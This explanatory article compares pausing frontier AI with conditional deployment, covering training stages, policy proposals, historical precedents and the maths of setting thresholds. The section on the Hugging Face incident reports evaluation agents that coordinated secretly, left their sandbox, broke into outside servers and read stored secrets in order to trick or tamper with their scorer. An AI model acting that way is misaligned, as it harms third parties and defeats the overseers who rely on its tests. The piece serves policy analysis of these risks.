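# Conditional deployment of AI systems and the arguments for a pause

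## Background: training, internal use and release of AI systems

Conditional deployment allows a developer to use or release an AI system only while specified safeguards are in place and demonstrably working. A pause halts training, internal use or release, either for a set time or until a stated condition for restarting is met. People who worry that the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe disagree about which of the two is the right response.

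The systems at issue are general-purpose AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Deployment means putting a model to practical use. It is internal when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, and external when the developer releases it to others. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, software that monitors the model and can stop it, and ordinary access controls on networks and accounts.

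### From training to general release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and wrote publicly about most stages of its training, internal use and release as they happened, which makes the model a convenient example.

Training has two parts. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large dataset through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. This is the slowest and most expensive part, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Post-training then refines the result, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores highly. Bengio and colleagues find that capability gains increasingly come from post-training.

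That shift matters for safety because a model in reinforcement learning often runs code and uses tools on real computers, sometimes with internet access. Harm is therefore possible months before any customer uses the model. The model may access systems without permission, and an intruder may steal its weights, which are stored on the developer's servers from the start. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability.

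It is the developer who can stop a training run. Under procedures OpenAI described in August 2026, automated monitors page its safety, security and research teams when a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, and the company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Outsiders in the United States have had much less say. OpenAI acted under its own framework when it slowed work on Astra that month, and a White House official told reporters that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for the federal government to have the power to temporarily halt development (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

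Testing takes place during training and continues afterward. The developer measures what the model can do and how it behaves, sometimes with outside help. For Astra, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with assessments by security experts and concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find new weaknesses in a wide range of hardened systems and build working attacks on them with no human directing it. No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation.

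Testing can itself be dangerous. To learn the limits of a model's ability, testers often run it with fewer safeguards than customers will meet, so the model may be at its most dangerous during testing. During one evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, which OpenAI then began disclosing to the maintainers. Good test results are also weaker evidence than they look. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. A few days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledging that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. During testing, the decision to stop still rests with the developer, which now has at least some measurements to base it on.

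The next stage is internal deployment, when staff use the model for the company's own code and research. The public hears less about this stage than any other. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment check that could block internal use of Astra if the model failed it. The check tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and stays responsive to human oversight. Possible harms at this stage include sabotage or intrusion by the model itself, since it may have access to sensitive systems. Recursive self-improvement also begins here, as developers use AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. A rule that covers only release would not address these risks. UA.News reports that Amodei has proposed legislation that would require a risk assessment before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial launch.

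In a limited release, the developer gives a small number of outsiders access to the system. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers it declined to name and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, once it was confident of the balance between defensive benefit and misuse. Deliberate misuse by customers becomes possible at this stage, but the developer knows who they are and can withdraw their access.

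General release followed on 3 September. The two stages overlapped for Astra because ordinary customers received the model while its most advanced cyber functions remained reserved for the testers. OpenAI also monitored all external use of Astra that involved tools, and warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, so the number of people who might attempt misuse is now very large. The developer can still refuse requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model, provided that the model runs only on computers the developer controls.

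Publishing a model's weights is the hardest step for a developer to reverse, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and remove its safety training, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, supported open weights in a July 2026 letter, arguing that people who defend computer systems need models comparable to the ones attackers use.

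### Misuse, theft and loss of control

The catastrophic risks in dispute fall into three kinds, and a developer's decision to release affects each of them differently.

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which a person uses a model to help build a weapon or attack computer systems. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that users had employed its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News. The disclosure is evidence of worrying use, but it does not show that anyone built a weapon. Several developers had already added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

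Theft of a model's weights would undo many of the protections against misuse. Like the user of an open-weight model, the thief could train away refusals and run the copy beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring and account bans. In a similar case in September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies allegedly used distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Distillation is theft only in a loose sense because it doesn't copy the weights, and it requires access to the model's answers. Weights can be stolen without that access, so even a model that a company never releases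 is at risk.

Loss of control occurs when a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and they fail to notice or cannot readily stop it. This can happen without a malicious user or theft of the system. Until recently, most examples came from laboratory demonstrations and thought experiments. The standard example is now an event at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym. In this evaluation, an agent (a model working by itself with software tools) must exploit a weakness in a given program and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may have no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI intended them to work separately and without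 internet access.

The agents got round both restrictions. They set up a shared message board, divided up work, and searched outside their test environment for anything that might help them pass. The search led them into the systems of other companies, chiefly Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and later deeper into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and none came from Astra.

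OpenAI and the investigators describe the agents' aim somewhat differently. OpenAI describes attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a primary cause. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so as to trick or tamper with it. Many agents already had the correct answer, but their reasoning relied on the mistaken belief that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The intrusion gained them no points. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators describe the agents as setting out to harm Hugging Face.

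The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, reached production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets. These figures come from OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The independent inquiry did not examine the extent of the compromise. OpenAI says that none of its own customer data was affected. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

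A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports.

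Both sides of the dispute can cite this record. OpenAI says that the safeguards it then applied to released products would have prevented the incident, which would mean that known protections had been left off. That conclusion rests on the company's own retrospective tests, and the independent investigators did not examine how effective the safeguards were. Someone who favours a halt can point out that the incident was caused mainly by a model that no customer was ever going to use, and that its developer failed to act on its own alarm. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater ability could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months of his writing, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, though he has a commercial interest in continuing development.

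### The dispute

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Amodei says the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Companies kept training and began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to levels of capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Calls to slow down returned in 2026. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers a July open letter on controlling the pace of AI development, alongside the Hugging Face attack. In August OpenAI halted some of its training, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its own risk report were followed (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September Amodei argued for pacing,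 which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". A day after that report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

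Pachocki's proposal shows how close the two positions can come, since it permits development under conditions but would stop it at the limit for as long as those conditions went unmet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and safeguard their models, so asking only whether to build AI misses half the problem. An advocate of a pause can accept that and reply that nobody yet knows how to build and safeguard models well enough. The two sides disagree about whether, while the evidence remains incomplete, developers should by default proceed with the safeguards they have or stop until adequate ones exist.

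## What separates a pause from conditional permission

Suppose one AI company forbids its staff to use a new model until its monitoring software catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts, and another lets its staff use a new model only if its software catches 95%. Most people would call the first policy a pause and the second conditional deployment, but both forbid the same acts. If each company's software catches 80%, neither company may run its model.

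### "Not until" and "only if"

Allowing an activity, such as internal use, "only if" specified safeguards are present is logically equivalent to forbidding it whenever they are absent. "Not until" the safeguards are present imposes the same prohibition for as long as they are absent. Of the four possible combinations of activity and safeguards, both rules forbid only the activity without the safeguards.

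A pause and conditional permission match less closely over time. Read literally, "not until" stops applying the first time the safeguards are in place. If a required monitor fails a month later, the pause is already over and the model may keep running, while "only if" takes it offline again. To cover such lapses, a pause needs a clause that brings the halt back. *We're not ready*, a 2023 discussion of pausing and responsible scaling, included a plan with such a clause. The halt would end once it was clear how to advance some distance with negligible catastrophic risk, and it would return before anyone went further. The piece said it was plausible that this stopping and starting should last for decades.

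Developers' own policies usually add an if-then condition, making safeguards mandatory only when a model has some dangerous capability, K. The rule becomes D → (not-K or S), which forbids the activity (D) only when the capability is present and the safeguards (S) are absent. A developer that knows whether K is true can apply this as easily as the simpler rule, D → S. If the developer does not know, the formula does not specify whether to proceed or wait.

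### "Pauses done right"

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had helped draft the company's first responsible scaling policy (RSP), an early name for a frontier safety framework. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he used the equivalence to argue that advocates of a pause presumably have some condition in mind for ending it, and should instead press for RSPs that contain that condition. People with no such condition want a stop, which he thought unrealistic at the time. He expected that even a stop would most likely come about through RSPs, with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet".

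Under his plan, developers would promise to stop scaling up their models when tests showed certain capabilities, and to resume only after meeting set safety and security targets. Governments would later turn these promises into law. At first, developers would rely mostly on capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. More powerful models would also need safety evaluations, which measure whether a model would try. Nobody knew how to do those reliably, so he wanted each policy to leave an explicit gap for them. If reliable safety evaluations still didn't exist when developers reached models that might be able to seize control, scaling would stay blocked until researchers understood models' internals well enough to rule out deception.

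For those models, Hubinger's RSP required a halt until the developer met a condition that nobody could yet meet. That was nearly all an advocate of a pause could ask for, provided that the developer noticed in time that the rule applied and then kept its promise, but critics doubted that it would do either.

The researcher David Krueger disputed the claim that capability evaluations were already reliable. He wrote that new ways of getting more out of a model appear often and unpredictably, and that a model with tools may be able to do much more than the same model alone. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put the claim too strongly, but he thought the problem was manageable, especially if a developer kept its largest model mostly in-house. Keeping a model in-house looks like a weaker safeguard since the Hugging Face incident, which began with models inside a developer's own test environment.

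In a comment on Hubinger's post, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the presumption that a pause would be temporary. A company that stops "until" it believes its models are safe still faces the competitive pressure that made it scale, and that pressure pushes it to restart early. He wanted outsiders to make the decision and to keep the halt in force "until or unless" the developer could show them that scaling was safe.

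Simeon Campos rejected the whole framework. He worked on AI standards and had studied safety rules in dangerous industries, chiefly nuclear power. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he compared RSPs with the usual procedure in such industries. An operator first decides how much risk is acceptable, in terms of likelihood and severity. It then lists the possible risks, estimates each one, and makes changes until all of them fall within the limit. For example, American regulators require reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 years.

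Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) start from capabilities, which Campos regarded as symptoms of risk, and set no limit on the risk itself. Anthropic's policy described a certain kind of escape by a model as "unlikely". Campos noted that this could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, so if a model did escape, nobody could tell whether the company had misjudged the risk or been unlucky. In conventional risk management, an operator who answers "we don't know" has failed. He proposed that an independent panel estimate figures such as the yearly chance that a state steals a given model. Some forecasters and researchers he asked put the yearly chance of extinction from Anthropic's next class of models above 1%, and as high as 5%. These figures are weak evidence because they come from an informal poll of people around him.

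He also attacked what he called the white knight clause, which lets a developer go ahead with a dangerous system if it believes that less careful rivals would otherwise create more risk. In his view, the clause "kills commitments" because every developer considers itself one of the careful ones.

Hubinger agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but he thought adopting them early would make stricter regulation easier later, because legislators would keep getting new occasions to act as AI grew more important to the economy. Campos expected dangerous systems to arrive before anyone could revise the rules.

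The record of voluntary promises so far supports Campos. Readers who returned to Hubinger's post pointed out that the first version of Anthropic's policy did not let the company use a rival's dangerous model as an excuse, while the second allowed it to consider lower safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to. One of them quoted Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of RSPs, as saying that the idea was never to promise a pause "no matter what everyone else is doing". Another reader judged in early 2025 that RSPs could still be pauses done right if regulation enforced them. Hubinger answered that his plan had included regulation from the start. A policy with an exception for competition is not equivalent to a pause, because it forbids less.

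### Five proposals and five differences

Proposals for a pause and for conditional permission differ in what happens while evidence is missing, who has to prove what, which activity stops, who decides, and whether anyone can meet the conditions for restarting.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Products already on the market could stay there.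 The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, instead calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition has no fixed duration. It would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

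The "conditional pause" came out of a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. Regulators would require developers to stop improving capabilities once standard evaluations showed a certain level of danger, with some margin for error. One suggested trigger was a model that could complete 80% of the subtasks needed to replicate itself, with 80% reliability. Development would resume once the developer had shown sufficient evidence that the risk would not arise. Participants also considered a permanent ban on progress towards AI of general human ability. The widest version would end new training runs and research into model designs, training algorithms and better chips.

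Amodei defines pacing as slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and third-party evaluators would confirm that they had. He would first place embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, inside each frontier company. After that, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He suggests checkpoints as one mechanism. According to NDTV Profit, a model that reached a capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. A model without that evidence would be paused at the checkpoint.

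The proposals differ most clearly when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. The 2023 signatories would have stopped training then, while under the conditional pause a developer continues until an evaluation detects danger. This makes the conditional pause easier to accept, but it also makes safety depend on the evaluation. Its supporters conceded that a simpler, unconditional halt would be harder to game and less likely to come too late, though they thought a cautious threshold could make the risk of pausing too late tiny. Amodei described the appeal to developers in a 2023 interview, quoted by a commenter on Hubinger's post, saying that a responsible scaling plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary".

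The burden of proof is separate from the default. A rule can require a developer to show that a model is safe and still let the developer use the model while preparing the case. Campos objected to something similar in Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which the company would report its risk management to outsiders after deployment, when it had already taken much of the risk. The standard of proof also varies. The 2023 letter uses "beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal trials, without giving a probability for it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a commentary by one of the 2025 signatories, grants that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe and argues for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things.

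The pause in the 2023 letter applies before training, based on a model's expected power. The conditional pause applies after training, when testers have a model to examine. This gives them better evidence but allows any harm that occurs during training. The 2025 statement does not affect current products. In the commentary, the signatory predicted that for the next few years no reasonable version of the prohibition would substantially affect AI development, partly because opponents themselves believed that superintelligence was not close. That prediction now looks less secure, because by September 2026 Amodei was reporting that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, which makes it harder to say which projects are attempts at superintelligence.

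Who decides ranges from the developer alone, under a voluntary RSP, to governments acting by treaty. Pacing falls in between. Embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps its commitments, but access to its offices and systems does not by itself give them the power to stop a training run. The 2025 statement does not specify who would decide, although a prohibition presumably requires governments.

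Whether anyone can meet the restart condition is the hardest of the five to judge. The 2023 letter includes both a six-month minimum, which will certainly pass, and agreed protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which may never exist. Aguirre later said the letter asked for a halt until developers could demonstrate safety, but the text supports this less firmly than he suggests. It sets a minimum duration and describes work to do in the meantime, without stating that the halt continues if the work fails. Institute staff did acknowledge in the FAQs that the wider reforms they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

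The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the conditions in the 2025 statement. He said he would have kept silent if it had simply been "we shouldn't do this ever", but he could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until somebody proved the technology safe. His objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who had assumed the clause was meant as a concession to people like Ball. Ball had a point, because the condition defeats itself if researchers can show that superintelligence is safe only by doing work that the ban forbids. Whether it does depends on how governments define "development", which the statement leaves open. One reader of the commentary asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had both scientific consensus and public buy-in before it arrived.

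The table sets the five proposals side by side. Where the original text is silent, the entry gives the most natural reading.

| Proposal | While evidence is missing | Who must prove what | What stops | Who decides | Can anyone meet the restart condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training stops for at least six months | Developers and experts must produce protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers, or governments if developers fail to act | The minimum time, yes; the standard of proof, perhaps never |
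| 2025 statement | The prohibition stays | Those who want to build must convince scientists and the public | Development of superintelligence | Presumably governments | Unclear, because it sets no measure of consensus or buy-in |
| Conditional pause | Development continues unless tests show danger | Tests must first show danger; the developer must then show safety | Further growth in capability | Regulators, using standard evaluations | Only if reliable evidence of safety is possible |
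| Pacing | Work continues more slowly, and a model may have to wait at a checkpoint | The developer, with confirmation from outside evaluators | A model's further development or use, at a checkpoint | Developers with embedded evaluators, later governments | Yes by design, if tests can show the required properties |
| Permanent ban | Everything stays stopped | Nobody, since no evidence would end the ban | Training and, in the widest version, related research | Governments, by international agreement | There is none |

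### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and the second would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The halt was a "not until" rule with a vague condition, since it would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had developed adequate ways to keep the new organisms from spreading.

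At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if the strictness of containment matched the estimated risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that allowed most experiments only if researchers met specific containment requirements. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and called for weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms.

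The Future of Life Institute cites Asilomar as a precedent for its letter, and the comparison is useful on one point. Hubinger complained that pause advocates had no concrete restart condition, but Berg's group had none at the start either, and the halt gave scientists time to write one. They had a great advantage because microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous organisms and mainly needed to decide which level of containment suited which experiment. Researchers have no equally well-tested way to contain a model that can attack computer systems. The DNA halt also relied on a small research community that depended largely on public money, and the work had little commercial value at the time.

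Even then, not everyone accepted that the scientists should decide. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at local universities. It allowed them again in early 1977, after a panel of residents recommended additional safeguards.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the United States government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop such work voluntarily. The halt was to last until advisers had assessed the risks and benefits and the government had written a policy.

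The government could meet that restart condition on its own, because it required a new procedure for judging experiments, not a finding that they were safe. NIH also made exceptions during the pause, allowing 10 of the 21 projects first affected to resume. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause. Reviewers now had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Instead of refusing a whole class of work by default, the government decided on each project separately, and applicants had to make the case for their own.

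A footnote in the 2023 letter lists gain-of-function research and human cloning among the technologies on which society has "hit pause". But the American pause on gain-of-function research covered only federal funding for work on three kinds of virus, and private or foreign laboratories could continue. This limitation would matter more for AI because private companies fund and conduct most frontier training.

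### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response.

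In April the authority published a list of demands. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, identify a valid legal basis for it, let people object to that use or have errors corrected, and ask users' ages. Service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had met most of the demands. The deadline for a full age-verification system was not until the end of September, so the authority accepted a promise for that part. Within two weeks the ban had become a conditional permission with a published checklist, though people still remember the episode as a ban. OpenAI could meet most of the checklist in a month because it consisted of notices, forms and settings, and didn't require solving an open scientific problem.

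The block was also sudden and affected one country, which allowed the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky to estimate its effects. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compiled the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing platform, in Italy and other European countries. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in Italian output after the block with the change over the same days in countries that still had ChatGPT. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

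To study evasion, Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy after the block with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose data had closely matched Italy's before the block. Use of tools to bypass the block rose significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people adapted quickly and that the effort of adapting disrupted their work.

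A fall of one half over two days is a large effect for so short a period, and later work by the same economists makes it look less certain. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) examined more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced users in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. The finding about evasion bears more directly on the choice of what to halt. An Italian developer could reach a service still running abroad with a few minutes' effort. The same tools would not get around a halt in training, because the model would not exist anywhere.

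## If-then commitments and how their thresholds are set

A promise to add safeguards once a model becomes dangerous is little use until someone decides what counts as dangerous, how to test for it and how early to act. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through those decisions for one example. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. He has a conflict of interest because he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

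In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if those safeguards are not ready. People can accept such a promise without agreeing on how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who expect them soon also expect the safeguards soon, while people who think they will never arrive expect the promise to require little more than some testing. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, calls the approach "worldview-agnostic" for this reason.

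### A model that could guide a novice to a weapon

Karnofsky's example is a model that could serve as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of them would want to. A model with the same knowledge would make expert advice available to anyone who wanted to make one.

The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests defining the person as someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a substantial chance as one above 10%. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

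Once a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The developer may store the model's weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because a thief could train away the model's refusals. For the same reason, Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding the release of the weights, though he thinks the benefits of open models might sometimes outweigh the risk.

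As a fallback, a developer that cannot provide these safeguards must neither deploy the model nor store it. This also rules out training the model, since training requires storing it. Karnofsky accepts that the developer would probably have to pause further development when warning signs appeared. An if-then commitment therefore includes a pause that starts only when tests find warning signs.

Ideally, testers would run an experiment in which novices try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert advise participants over Slack in place of the model, which shows where advice helps most and yields transcripts for building quicker tests. In 2024 most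 testers simply asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers these badly is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but good answers cannot establish that a model is dangerous, because it may still be far from able to give such advice.

Test results can also understate or overstate a model's abilities. Testers may miss some of what a model can do, as Krueger warned, and the model may do worse on new problems than on ones it memorised from its training data. Because of these errors, and because safeguards take time to build, Karnofsky recommends that developers leave a safety margin by acting when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

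Most of these parts are now common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies share, including conditions for halting development, thorough efforts to elicit a model's full capabilities, and a testing schedule, though the details vary.

### Choosing the trigger

The first developers to publish thresholds did not explain how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria:

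- The capability poses a plausible threat to society.
- The safeguards against it are hard to build, since developers should simply adopt easy ones at once.
- Without safeguards, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

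The damage criterion excludes a lot. A model that was very useful for fraud, for example, might not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. Karnofsky arrived at six candidates. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for novices and the other for state programmes of moderate means. Two more concern cyberattacks, and the last two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He presented all six as a sketch, because nobody had yet published an in-depth study of how such harms would come about.

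Karnofsky paired the triggers with "limit evals", the hardest tests that would be practical to run within a year or so. In the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, the developer would have no practical way to show that the model lacked the dangerous ability, and should act as though it might have it. A bare if-then rule has no such default for cases where nobody knows whether the capability is present. Karnofsky concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that the approach is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

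OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, proposes a different kind of trigger, using shared thresholds based mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor the model reliably.

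Developers can measure perplexity without first guessing which weapon or attack to worry about. But perplexity does not meet Karnofsky's first criterion, which is a direct connection to a particular threat. It may also miss much of what a model gains in post-training, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do.

### How early the alarm must sound

The size of a safety margin depends on how fast capability grows, how often the developer tests, and how long the safeguards take to build. The following figures illustrate this and do not describe any real threshold.

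Suppose a developer measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work, and danger begins at 16-hour tasks. The length doubles every 4 months, the developer runs tests every 3 months, and the safeguards take 6 months to build.

In the worst case, the model is just below the alarm level on the day of a test and passes it the next day. The developer finds out 3 months later and then spends 6 months building safeguards, so the model improves for 9 months after it passes the alarm. That is 9/4 doublings, and 2^(9/4) is about 4.8. The alarm must sound at one 4.8th of the danger level, or about 3.4 hours. The general formula is:

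alarm level = danger level ÷ 2^((test interval + building time) ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 7 months, the model's capability grows by a factor of only 2^(9/7), about 2.4, in the same 9 months. The alarm can then be set as high as about 6.6 hours.

Underestimating the pace of progress is worse than overestimating it. If the developer assumes a doubling time of 7 months and the true figure is 4, the model's time horizon grows from 6.6 hours to 16 in about 5 months, and the model can reach the danger level almost 4 months before the safeguards are ready. If the developer makes the opposite mistake, it finishes the safeguards at least 6 months earlier than necessary, which costs money but is safe.

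The calculation assumes that the developer keeps improving the model while it builds the safeguards. If it instead pauses development when a model reaches the alarm threshold, only the 3 months of progress between tests count. The divisor falls to 2^(3/4), about 1.7, and the alarm threshold can rise to about 9.5 hours. A developer that wants to avoid any pause must therefore start on the safeguards very early, when its models are still much further from the danger level.

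The tests must also measure capability correctly. If testers elicit only half of a model's capability, the alarm threshold has to be halved, to about 1.7 hours in the original example. Sudden jumps in capability would require an even larger margin.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a threshold. In a review of its first year under the policy, still posted on its updates page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. In October 2024 it replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It also allowed six months between tests because the shorter interval had led to rushed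 work.

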